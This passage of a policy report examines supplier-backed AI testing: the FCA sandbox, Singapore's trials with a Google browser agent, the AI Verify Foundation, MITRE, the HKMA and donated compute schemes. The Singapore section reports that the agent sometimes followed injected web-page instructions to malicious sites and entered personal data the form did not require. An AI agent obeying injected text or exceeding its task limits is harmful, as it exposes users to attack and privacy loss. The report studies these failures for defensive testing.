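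The FCA did publish a price for help with AI Live Testing. Find a Tender lists a £280,560 contract, before tax, with Advai, which had earlier worked for the UK AI Security Institute. The FCA signed it on 22 September 2025, eight days before the first Supercharged Sandbox cohort began. The public records of these two parts of the FCA's AI programme are very different because AI Live Testing relied on a paid contract, while the sandbox relied partly on a collaboration.

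### Supervising some of the same companies

The FCA also helps oversee several of the largest cloud companies. Many banks and insurers rent from the same few providers, so one failure could disrupt much of the financial system. The Treasury can therefore designate a supplier as a "critical third party". The FCA oversees it jointly with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

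The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four critical third parties. Their designations took effect on 13 July 2026, the day the second sandbox cohort started. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported on 17 November that the total had reached nine. Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic is among the nine.

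Designated companies must manage the risks to the services that UK finance depends on. They must also keep regulators and customers informed, especially during a major incident. The three regulators can collect information, assess how well a service would withstand disruption and intervene to make it more resilient. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* adds that annual review meetings will cover the main risks.

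The regime does not cover the rest of a company's business, and designation is not the same as FCA authorisation. Banks and insurers remain responsible for checking their own suppliers. The oversight concerns resilience, so it does not assess whether an AI model gives accurate or fair answers. It also does not set rules for a supplier's partnerships with the regulators. An outage in the sandbox would inconvenience about 20 organisations but hardly threaten financial stability, so hosting prototypes is unlikely to be a priority for the regime.

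Amazon has overlapping relationships with the sandbox and the FCA. According to Rathbone, its cloud business hosted the first cohort's GPUs. The FCA has jointly overseen that business since July 2026. Amazon is also the partner of Ubyx, a firm the FCA selected for the second cohort. The FCA has not explained what the partnership involves or which part of Amazon it concerns. The designation for joint oversight applies to one legal entity, Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, so the partner could be a different part of the group. No published evidence shows that Amazon's other roles affected the choice of Ubyx or the FCA's oversight of AWS.

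The overlap could grow if the Treasury designates more AI companies. Linklaters notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated before the end of 2026. UK financial firms already depend heavily on outside AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that third-party AI had reached 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

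The Treasury makes the final decision, but the FCA says the Treasury generally acts on the three regulators' recommendations. The FCA could therefore have to advise on whether Anthropic, a partner in its sandbox, should come under FCA oversight. The partnership would give the FCA useful knowledge of Anthropic's products, but also a reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the three regulators are consulting on how to recover these costs until 19 January 2027. If they decide to charge the designated companies, the FCA could be collecting fees from AWS while its sandbox runs on AWS machines. Many regulators charge the companies they supervise, and a compulsory fee gives a company much less influence than a contribution it can withdraw.

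### The case for the sandbox, and its limits

The FCA argues that the sandbox helps firms that have ideas for using AI but lack the means to test them. Without it, a small company would need to find GPUs, realistic financial data and regulatory advice separately. The FCA also expects the programme to support economic growth, and it hopes to learn from it how firms use AI. It has said it will rely on its existing rules and avoid new ones specifically for AI, which makes this practical experience more valuable to it. The number of applicants suggests that firms want this kind of support.

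Nvidia was also an obvious partner, since it dominates the AI chip market and many participants would have used its products anyway. But the FCA did not say in its announcements how it chose Nvidia or Anthropic, or whether it approached any of their competitors.

The choice is harder to justify by market share for AI models, because several companies offer strong ones. NayaOne invites customers on its website to test Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and open models on identical data, so it can evidently compare them. The FCA's description of the second cohort mentions only Claude, but that does not mean participants have to use it. In the first cohort, Rathbone's team chose which models to download.

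How much a participant depends on a supplier varies with how it uses the tools. A firm that writes its software with Claude Code can switch to another programming assistant fairly easily, because it keeps the finished code. A firm whose product sends every customer question to Claude would have to adjust and retest the product before changing models. A prototype that relies on Nvidia's software may also need changes to run elsewhere, and Nvidia's licence terms affect what the firm can keep using after the sandbox closes.

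Rathbone's experience is evidence that a firm can avoid much of this dependence. His team normally used Microsoft's Azure cloud and spent part of the first few weeks adapting its application to AWS. It then set up the application to run on Azure, on a local computer or on the sandbox's GPUs, and could switch between them by changing a setting. The team later promoted this flexibility to regulated customers, who could bring their own AI model.

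But the team got this flexibility from Aspire, a free Microsoft development tool it already knew well, not from the sandbox. A start-up with less experience might build on whatever the platform offers, especially when its GPU sessions are short. The firms the FCA most wants to help, those without their own infrastructure, may be the most likely to leave with a product tied to one supplier. One participant's account is not enough to establish how common this is, and the FCA has not published figures on which tools firms kept using.

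The FCA states that taking part does not indicate its "approval, endorsement, or authorisation" of a product or service. This should stop participants from presenting their place in the cohort as regulatory approval. However, the statement does not mention the companies that supply the sandbox.

Those companies can also benefit from the association. On its website, NayaOne displays the number of applicants to the FCA's programme, lists the FCA among the institutions "building with NayaOne" and urges visitors to "Prove your AI where the industry does." The FCA's press release for the launch quoted an Nvidia executive promoting the company's "full stack accelerated computing platform". Rusu ended her speech by describing the sandbox as "Powered by NayaOne and supercharged by Nvidia".

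## Supplier-backed testing in Singapore, the United States and other countries

Firms in the UK financial regulator's sandbox use suppliers' tools to test their own products. Singapore's government has tested a supplier's product, an AI agent from Google, and Google helped choose the agent's tasks and write the report on its performance. In the United States, a non-profit runs a sandbox for federal agencies on a machine it bought from Nvidia. Hong Kong's banking regulator relies on a government-owned data centre.

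### Singapore's sandboxes with Google

In July 2023, Singapore's government and Google Cloud launched AI Trailblazers, a programme with two generative AI sandboxes, one for public agencies and one for companies. Both were free for up to three months. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said participants could use Google Cloud's computing power, development tools and engineers to build prototypes (*Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, 2025).

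The programme was closer to a free trial of Google's cloud than to a public test of it. Teo said it had created momentum inside the participating organisations and caught the attention of their peers. Like compute credits, it also gave Google potential paying customers.

Teo used the same speech, at a Google Cloud event in August 2025, to announce a sandbox for AI agents. Three public bodies took part:

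- the Cyber Security Agency (CSA)
- GovTech, which builds the government's digital services
- the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both promotes and regulates the technology and media industries

Google gave them early access to a tool from its Project Mariner that lets an AI model operate a web browser. The model processes a screenshot, selects where to click or what to type, and uses the next screenshot to check the result.

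Teo said better data protection and a new way of offering Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, had made the sandbox possible. GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* describes the new offering as an "air-gapped" cloud, which has no connection to outside networks. An agent on such a cloud could not visit public websites, so at least some of the trials probably ran elsewhere. The official accounts do not mention a price for the early access or what Google received in return.

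### What the agents did

The trials lasted about four months. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026), the participants chose three uses with different levels of risk. Google, which supplied the model, was one of the participants, so it also had a say in the tests.

In the first trial, the agent checked how fast pages on government websites loaded and whether the search function worked. It also found the faults that testers had planted, which included inactive pages, filler text and addresses from an unfinished version of a site. Conventional testing software follows a fixed script and can miss faults its programmer did not anticipate, whereas an agent can read a page and notice that the text makes no sense.

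The second trial used the agent to test other AI systems. Before a public agency launches a chatbot, someone has to send it many difficult or harmful requests and check the answers. The agent entered these requests in several languages and on several kinds of interface. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the agent entered the prompts with almost full accuracy, which is a narrower task than judging whether the chatbot's answers were safe. The CSA's summary concludes that the method saves a great deal of manual work but is "not entirely error free", and it gives no error rate.

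Early in this trial, the default content filters on Google's model interrupted testing by blocking some prompts as unhelpful or potentially harmful, although a safety test needs such prompts. There is no sign that Google intended this, and the filters make sense for ordinary users. But a product setting can affect a test by accident, as can the rationing of GPU sessions in the FCA's sandbox. If the filters had blocked only a few prompts and nobody had noticed, the chatbots would have faced an easier test than the agencies planned.

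In the third trial, the agent helped people apply for social assistance. It could guide a user through a whole application and ask for missing financial details. It was much less reliable at leaving out information that the form did not require. When the testers gave it such information, it entered some of it in a significant number of cases, and only occasionally asked a human first. Its screenshots could also capture identity numbers and other personal data that happened to be on the screen.

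The testers also tried indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an advertisement on a web page. The agent could mistake these instructions for part of its task. In the social assistance trial, it occasionally visited potentially malicious websites after mistaking text on a page for an instruction. According to the CSA's summary, such an attack could lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own programs on someone else's computer.

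### The white paper and its authors

The partners published their findings on 20 May 2026. They advise beginning with controlled tests and introducing agents gradually. A human should approve high-risk actions in advance, while an organisation can review lower-risk ones afterwards if it can reverse them and the people affected have a way to complain. Products should be secure by default, but testers should be able to change some settings within limits, a recommendation that fits the trouble with the content filters.

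Two other recommendations affect Google's own business. One divides responsibility for security between the company that provides the model, the organisation that deploys it and the person who uses it, depending on who is best placed to manage each risk. This approach is reasonable and common in cloud computing, but the exact division determines how much blame falls on a company like Google when an agent goes wrong. The other calls for open standards that let agents from different companies work together, and gives the example of Agent2Agent, a protocol Google created. Google has since handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software, so competitors can use it too. Even so, being named as an example in a government paper gives the protocol an advantage over the alternatives.

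It is unclear whether the agencies or Google drafted the document's findings about the agent's weaknesses, or who suggested Agent2Agent. IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026) lists the document as a "Google Whitepaper" and, a few lines later, calls it "shared". MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026), a release from Google and Teo's ministry, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, calls it a joint paper by Google and the three agencies. Google's *Accelerating AI impact in Singapore* uses almost the same words. None of the three identifies who wrote each section.

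The paper reported real failures in a Google product, which suggests that the company did not use the sandbox purely as advertising. The public summaries are less useful for judging how serious the failures were, because they use phrases such as "a significant number of cases". They also do not compare Google's agent with a competitor's, so an agency choosing a product would learn about the general risks of browser agents but not whether Google's was better or worse.

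On the day the white paper came out, the ministry and Google announced a National AI Partnership covering health research, education, start-ups and AI safety. The partnership rests on a memorandum of understanding, and neither side gave a price. Google was therefore negotiating a much broader relationship with the government while finishing a report on its own product with three government agencies. There is no evidence that this changed the report.

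Two days earlier, Teo (2026) had said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that countries may come to rely on AI systems they "do not control and cannot fully inspect". She added that policymakers might not know how companies had decided who could use the systems. Singapore could not outspend the largest countries on AI, she said, so it would compete on trust. She also said its public institutions needed enough expertise to ask the right questions. Running trials with Google is one way to build that expertise.

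### Reports of a state laboratory

Inside Telecom's *Singapore Partners with Nvidia, Google DeepMind, and OpenAI at ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reported that in May Teo had also announced "a state-backed laboratory dedicated to stress-testing frontier models" for Singapore.

The official record does not support the claim of a laboratory for frontier models in Singapore. IMDA's release describes two other facilities. One is an Nvidia research laboratory that will work on robotics and on making AI computing more efficient. The other is a testbed in the Punggol Digital District, where IMDA, two other public institutions and eight companies will try out delivery, cleaning and security robots in public spaces. Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, called Punggol a "frontier testbed", which may have caused the confusion. The speech does not mention a laboratory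 for frontier models either, so there is no confirmed facility for a supplier to equip.

Singapore has instead sought access to frontier models through agreements with companies. In June 2026 IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum to develop ways of testing models together, including how safely they work in different languages. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that IMDA acknowledged Microsoft is not a leading developer of frontier models, unlike OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But IMDA pointed out that Microsoft's cloud offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Microsoft's own.

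A cloud company can therefore give testers access to models it did not build, though how useful this is depends on the kind of access. Any paying customer can send requests to a released model on Microsoft's cloud. Testing a model before its release, or with its safeguards switched off, would normally also need the developer's permission. Lee's report does not mention computing power or payment, and describes the two sides as still exploring how to get access. Microsoft has similar agreements with the UK and US safety institutes.

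Four months later, Singapore's ministry signed a memorandum directly with a developer, Anthropic, which promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The company announced the agreement at an event for the opening of its Singapore office.

### Who governs the AI Verify Foundation

Singapore also has a permanent organisation, the AI Verify Foundation, in which suppliers help direct the development of testing tools. It is a non-profit company wholly owned by IMDA, according to its *About the Foundation*. The foundation publishes free software for testing AI. One tool, also called AI Verify, checks conventional AI systems for fairness, robustness and whether people can understand their decisions. Another, Project Moonshot, tests applications built on large language models, partly by giving them exam questions,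 such as a true-or-false question that wrongly describes nasi lemak, a local coconut rice dish, as Indian.

Cloud companies were involved before the AI Verify Foundation existed. The Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* names AWS, Google and Microsoft among the companies that IMDA consulted when it first developed AI Verify. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future* (2023) lists seven "premier" members at the Foundation's launch: IMDA, Aicadium, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce. There are now nine. Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek, is no longer listed, and AWS, Dell and the testing company Resaro have joined.

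The AI Verify Foundation's membership charter gives each premier member one seat and one vote on a governing committee. The committee advises on strategy and membership and sets the direction of the Foundation's products. If its members cannot reach consensus, they decide by majority vote, with at least two-thirds of the premier members' representatives present. The elected chair can break a tie. Meetings are confidential unless the committee chooses otherwise, so outsiders cannot normally learn how a company voted.

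The nine premier members, including IMDA, have one vote each. A meeting needs six representatives, and if only six attend, four votes are enough to pass a decision. AWS, Google, Microsoft and IBM, which all rent out cloud computing, could together supply those four votes. With Dell, which sells servers for AI, and Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, they have two-thirds of the votes, the share the charter requires for changing its own rules.

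The companies probably have less power than this arithmetic implies. Several compete with each other, and there is no evidence that they vote as a group. The charter also states that premier members do not have the legal rights of a company's members. IMDA owns the Foundation and could presumably overrule the committee or change its role. The Foundation releases its code under an open-source licence, so anyone can inspect a test, and a government that disliked a change could keep using the older version or write its own. The suppliers probably have the most influence over which tools the Foundation builds next, because nobody can inspect a test that the committee decided not to develop.

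The charter does not mention a membership fee, but it leaves members' benefits and duties to separate agreements, which could require a payment. It is therefore unknown what premier members pay, or whether any of them gives the Foundation computing power.

Google has a particularly broad role. It votes on the Foundation's direction, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is working with IMDA and the benchmark developer MLCommons on safety tests for different languages and for images and sound. Google also makes models that such tests are likely to cover. Google and AWS were among more than 50 organisations that contributed to Singapore's updated guidance on governing AI agents. Officials who write tests and guidance benefit from these companies' experience, but the same companies are then involved at almost every stage.

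The Foundation has also begun to accredit companies that test AI. In May, EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) described the programme as reportedly the first of its kind in Asia. Jailbreaking a system means getting around its safeguards. In October, AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that IMDA had unveiled an accreditation scheme and a guide to testing AI agents.

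Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers a firm's technical skill, finances, reputation and readiness to do the work. The Foundation does not list independence from AI developers or cloud companies among its criteria, though it may consider this under another heading. Resaro is also in an awkward position, because it sells AI testing and has a vote in the organisation that accredits its competitors. The charter does not specify whether the committee takes part in individual accreditation decisions.

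A separate programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, matches testing companies with organisations that use generative AI. IMDA and the Foundation do not charge for introductions, and they are working towards paying part of the testers' fees. Singapore's regulators may observe unless a participant refuses. The programme creates a market for outside testing that does not depend on supplier donations, although testers may offer a free first test to win paid work.

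### MITRE's sandbox for US agencies

The American case works differently. In May 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that manages six research centres for the US government, announced a Federal AI Sandbox built on an Nvidia DGX SuperPOD, a ready-made cluster that combines GPU servers with fast networking, storage and software. MITRE planned to spend $20 million on a system with 256 GPUs and to have it running by the end of that year.

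MITRE was therefore a customer of Nvidia. Whether Nvidia gave it a discount or free support is unknown. The price comes to about $78,000 per GPU, including the rest of the system. Renting 256 GPUs continuously at an assumed $3 an hour would have cost MITRE about $6.7 million a year, so the purchase would take roughly three years to pay for itself, before counting electricity and staff. If the machine stood idle half the time, it would take about six years. Owning the machine also lets agencies work with sensitive data on a system that no cloud company controls.

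Federal agencies can use the sandbox through their existing contracts with MITRE's research centres. This saves them a new procurement, but it also means start-ups and outside researchers cannot simply apply, as firms can in the UK. Researchers have a separate national programme, the NAIRR. MITRE intended the machine mainly for training and adapting models to agencies' own work, so it resembles the FCA's sandbox more than a safety institute's test of a developer's model. The agency and MITRE's staff decide what to run, and owning the hardware means they do not need Nvidia's permission for each test.

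Federal rules require research centres of this kind to avoid organisational conflicts of interest and to disclose their affairs fully to the agency that sponsors them. The government is therefore well informed about the work, but the rules do not require the same openness towards the public. It is unknown how many agencies have used the machine, for how many hours and at what charge.

### Hong Kong's publicly owned supplier

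In August 2024, Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), set up its generative AI sandbox with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park and business incubator. Banks use Cyberport's AI supercomputing centre to test their projects and get feedback from the HKMA as they work. The first group had 10 banks and 15 projects, including tools for managing risk, detecting fraud and serving customers. Four technology companies worked with the banks. The second group had 20 banks, 27 projects and 14 technology companies.

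This is the closest foreign equivalent to the FCA's sandbox, but Cyberport, which supplies the computing power, has the same owner as the regulator, so it has less reason to use the sandbox to win customers for a particular cloud. Even with public ownership, though, a private supplier is still indirectly involved, because Cyberport has to get its chips from someone. The technology companies that work with the banks may also want to sell them products later. Cyberport's charges for the sandbox and the terms on which it obtained its chips are unknown.

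### The cases compared

The table uses "unknown" where the public record does not settle the point.

| Case | What the supplier contributed | Supplier | Terms | Who sets the tests | What the partners published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: AI Trailblazers | Cloud computing, tools and engineers | Google | Free for up to three months; other terms unknown | No common test; participants built prototypes | General account of the programme; computing use unknown |
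| Singapore: AI Agents Sandbox | Early access to a browser agent, and work on the trials | Google | Price and conditions unknown | Google and three agencies chose the uses together | Joint white paper; authors of each part unknown |
| Singapore: AI Verify Foundation | Advice and votes on its direction; any money or computing power unknown | AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Dell and others | Public charter; fees and individual agreements unknown | Foundation develops tools with guidance from premier members | Code, charter and member list; meetings normally confidential |
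| Singapore: Microsoft memorandum | Joint work on test methods; model access still under discussion in June 2026 | Microsoft | Memorandum of understanding; any payment unknown | IMDA and Microsoft develop methods together | Announcement; test results unknown |
| United States: MITRE sandbox | DGX SuperPOD with 256 GPUs | Nvidia | MITRE paid; total cost $20 million; any discount unknown | Agencies and MITRE | Cost and design; hours, users and charges unknown |
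| Hong Kong: HKMA sandbox | Computing power | Cyberport, owned by the government | Charges and chip suppliers' terms unknown | Banks propose projects; HKMA selects them and gives feedback | Numbers of banks and projects; computing use unknown |

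## Donated computing power for safety research

The sandboxes in Singapore and Hong Kong let organisations try out particular products. Technology companies also donate computing power to researchers who study how to test and control AI in general, and safety institutes may later use the researchers' methods. Three large schemes provide this computing power: the UK's Alignment Project, a pledge by Nvidia to UK researchers, and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, which also supports many other kinds of AI research.

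### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. It pays for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the backing at over £15 million and listed three kinds of support:

- grants of up to £1 million
- up to £5 million in AWS credits
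- venture capital for start-ups working on alignment

The first funders included AWS, Anthropic, Canada's AI safety institute, two UK research agencies and several philanthropic organisations. In February 2026, total funding rose by £12 million to £27 million. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money. Microsoft also joined then, but the announcement does not give the size of its contribution. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

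It is unclear whether these totals include the AWS credits. If the £27 million is all cash, the 60 projects received £450,000 each on average. If it includes £5 million in credits, they averaged about £367,000 in cash and £83,000 in credits. Both figures fit the published range of £50,000 to £1 million per grant. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the £27 million as supporting computing as well as people, which is consistent with either case.

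More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions. AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, then shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team had about four weeks to improve its proposal with the help of a "research sponsor". A separate panel assessed the final versions so that sponsors did not judge proposals they had helped to write.

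Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder also "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. AWS and Anthropic thus had a formal way to influence which projects won, although the guidance does not give them a veto or specify how much their scores count. The institute's account of the finished round mentions expert reviewers and a "moderation board", but no scoring by funders. The original timetable put the decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI and Microsoft publicly joined, so those two companies may have joined too late to score the first round.

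The project also has a seven-member advisory board. One adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is not a listed funder. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. None of the seven has a listed post at AWS, Anthropic or Microsoft.

Advisers may also have conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio sits on the advisory board, and one of the first grants went to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. AISI mentioned this connection when it announced the grant. The government describes the board as leading the project, but it is unclear whether advisers discuss individual applications or step aside when they have an interest in one.

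AISI puts together a package of cash, credits and expert help for each winning team. It normally pays the cash monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its progress. The published guidance does not specify how long the AWS credits last or which services they cover. The project's website now also lists API credits, which pay for sending requests to a developer's model. AISI has not named the supplier, though OpenAI and Anthropic both sell this kind of access.

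In February the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, but gives no reason. The institute does expect to run other academic grants.

### Nvidia's pledge to UK researchers

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia promised UK researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. That is about seven times the Alignment Project's total, assuming $1.30 to the pound. The computing power is for research on making AI agents safer and more secure, according to the company's statement as reported in Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). Most of it will go to the wider research community, and the rest to three named recipients.

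The University of Oxford leads the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which develops AI systems that learn, adapt and work alongside people. University College London leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), which is exploring new open-source designs for AI. Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics. BOLD and SOFAIR appear from these descriptions to do general AI research, so how much safety work they do with Nvidia's help will depend on which of their projects qualify.

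Both labs already had public money. In June the government had announced up to £60 million for them over six years, or about £10 million a year between them, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). Nvidia has not disclosed how much computing each lab will get. A week after Nvidia's announcement, Carrillo (2026) reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that Imperial had given no details of the projects or departments that would benefit.

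Nvidia will deliver the computing power through UK cloud companies that use its chips. Radar Digital reports that Nvidia has not yet settled on the companies, the technical design or the commercial terms. The press coverage does not name anyone who will allocate the computing time. Nvidia could choose the projects itself or leave the choice to a research council or an academic panel. Who decides matters most for the wider community's share, because it is the largest and has no named recipients.

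AISI is not a named recipient either, although some coverage could suggest that it is. The summary line of trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) describes Nvidia as supporting AISI, but the article itself discusses only the institute's reputation. Meese's *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* (2026) and The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) mention AISI as background to Britain's ambitions in AI safety. AISI might still qualify as part of the wider research community. If it does not, Nvidia will be equipping the researchers whose methods AISI may use, but not the institute itself.

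The planned research covers ways to protect AI agents, the security of open models and tests of threats in controlled environments. Radar Digital adds that researchers will develop reproducible benchmarks, partly by working with OpenShell and Sentry, two Nvidia technologies for securing agents. Outside researchers could find flaws in these products before many companies rely on them. But a benchmark built around OpenShell could help Nvidia make OpenShell a standard. Nvidia has not published the terms for researchers, which will determine whether it can see or delay the findings.

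The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the pledge a donation, while several headlines called it an investment. Nvidia also plans conventional investments. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) names five British start-ups: Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane. They work on subjects such as biology, infrastructure risks and quantum computing, and none appears to specialise in AI safety.

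### The US National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation, or NSF, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 to give American researchers and teachers access to AI resources they could not afford. Federal agencies contributed supercomputer time, data and expertise, and 28 companies and non-profits promised contributions of their own. These are some of the main ones:

| Contributor | Contribution | Focus or conditions |
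|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in total, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud | Includes Nvidia's software and help from its specialists |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud | Also gives access to AI models, including OpenAI's |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in access to its models | $1 million for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society; the rest for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
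| AWS | Credits for at least 20 projects | Amazon's storage, computing and AI services |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
| Cerebras, a chip maker | Time on its AI computers | Its staff help to select and define projects |
| EleutherAI, a non-profit | 100,000 GPU-hours | Training a large AI model for scientific research |

NSF lists some gifts in dollars, some in hours and some as a number of projects, so they can't be added up. One partner gave a million GPU-hours, enough to run about 114 GPUs for a year. At $2 to $4 an hour, that gift was worth $2 million to $4 million. Nvidia's $24 million would have bought 6 million to 12 million hours at the same prices, but the list does not include the hourly price Nvidia used.

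Researchers apply for resources through a central website. According to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), NAIRR allocates the resources in a monthly cycle, separately from NSF's grant competitions. The companies help allocate what they give. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) refers to technical staff at the partner companies who are "directly involved in the allocation and utilization of their respective resources". One practical reason is that a company's engineers can judge whether a researcher's program will run well on unusual chips, such as those Cerebras makes. But the same engineers could also prefer projects that make the chips look good.

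The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), but NSF is now turning it into a long-term programme. On 1 September, NSF announced $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

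The new money is $7 million a year and pays for a website, user support, training and coordination. NSF does not let the centre spend it on buying or running the computers researchers use, so NAIRR will still need federal machines and company donations for its computing power. It is unclear which companies will renew their pilot commitments. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years. No law specifically establishes NAIRR, although MeriTalk reports that earlier in 2026, senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to do so.

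### How much computing $50 million buys

Nvidia has not announced which chips UK researchers will use or what hourly price it used to value them. Rental prices depend on the chip, the provider and the length of the contract, so the table uses an assumed range of $2 to $4 per GPU-hour. Dividing $50 million by the price gives the number of GPU-hours, and dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the number of GPUs that could run continuously for a year. The last column compares this with Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol. Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes it as the UK's most powerful computer, with 5,400 Nvidia chips.

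| Assumed price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours a year | GPUs running all year | Share of Isambard-AI's chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 25 million | about 2,850 | 53% |
| $3 | 16.7 million | about 1,900 | 35% |
| $4 | 12.5 million | about 1,430 | 26% |

The comparison with Isambard-AI is rough, since a newer chip does more work in an hour. MITRE's federal sandbox offers a check on whether the prices are realistic. Its planned cost of about $78,000 per GPU comes to about $1.80 an hour over five years of continuous use, before electricity and staff. A cloud company charging $2 an hour for similar hardware would have little left for its other costs, so the lower two rows may be closer to what researchers get.

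Even at $4 an hour, this is a lot of computing for university research. If 100 teams shared the 1,900 GPUs in the middle row equally, each would have 19 running all year. The Alignment Project's AWS credits are worth much less, at £5 million. Split among 60 projects, that is about £83,000 each, which would pay for three GPUs for a year at an assumed £3 an hour.

Because Nvidia made its pledge in dollars, the amount of computing can change over the five years. If the market price of a GPU-hour fell from $4 to $2, researchers could get twice as many hours in the last year as in the first, but only if Nvidia valued the computing at current prices. If it kept using the original price, it could meet its pledge with the same number of hours each year.

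### Why a gift can cost less than its stated value

Donated computing time can cost a cloud company much less than its list price. That price has to cover the chips, the building, electricity, staff and a profit, and the company pays for much of this before a researcher logs in. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, an hour of free use costs the company little more than the electricity and some technical support. Large customers also negotiate discounts, so the company might not have earned the list price from anyone. Credits that researchers leave unused cost it almost nothing.

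This reasoning is weaker when computing power is scarce. If a paying customer would have used the donated hour, the company loses that revenue, and the gift costs it closer to the market price. Cloud spending is growing quickly, so the companies supplying Nvidia's pledge may have few idle chips.

Nvidia's own cost is harder to estimate, because other companies will provide the service. Presumably Nvidia will pay them or give them something else of value, such as cheaper chips. But these companies are also its customers, so if they bought new machines to serve the researchers, much of what Nvidia spent could come back to it as sales. At the price MITRE paid, a 1,900-GPU system would cost about $150 million, or 60% of the five-year pledge. In that case, Nvidia's net cost would be the cost of making the hardware, plus the cloud companies' other expenses and profit. If the cloud companies used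 machines they already owned, Nvidia would make no extra sales.

Nvidia could donate computing power to safety researchers at almost no extra cost by giving them capacity that it already has to buy under an existing contract. AIwire (2025) reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy any capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave cannot sell, under a $6.3 billion deal that runs until 2032. CoreWeave is building data centres in the UK. Nvidia has not announced any plan to donate this capacity, and CoreWeave may not be one of the suppliers.

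In 2026 Nvidia also introduced a way to share in its cloud partners' income. Newer cloud companies often struggle to borrow enough to buy chips, even when customers have signed long contracts. Nvidia now provides "credit support" to help a cloud company obtain its hardware. The company pays the normal price for the hardware, rents it out, and gives Nvidia a share of the rental income. Two of the first companies to sign up were Sharon AI, which is installing up to 40,000 GPUs, and Firmus, which is building a site in Indonesia for up to 170,000.

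If Nvidia used this model for the UK pledge, part of its donation would return as rental income. For example, if it paid a cloud company $50 million for a year of computing and was entitled to 20% of the revenue, it would get $10 million back, on top of its earnings from selling the chips. The 20% is illustrative, as Nvidia's announcement does not give the actual share. The announcement lists research organisations among the users the model could serve but does not mention the UK pledge. Whether the model applies will depend on which companies Nvidia chooses and the contracts it signs with them.

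A research team that could not otherwise afford a GPU gains as much from a donated GPU hour that cost the donor 50 cents as from one that cost $3. The donor's cost matters more when governments compare contributions, for example if a fund adds £5 million in credits from one company to £5 million in cash from another and treats the two companies as equally generous.

### What credits make possible, and what they leave out

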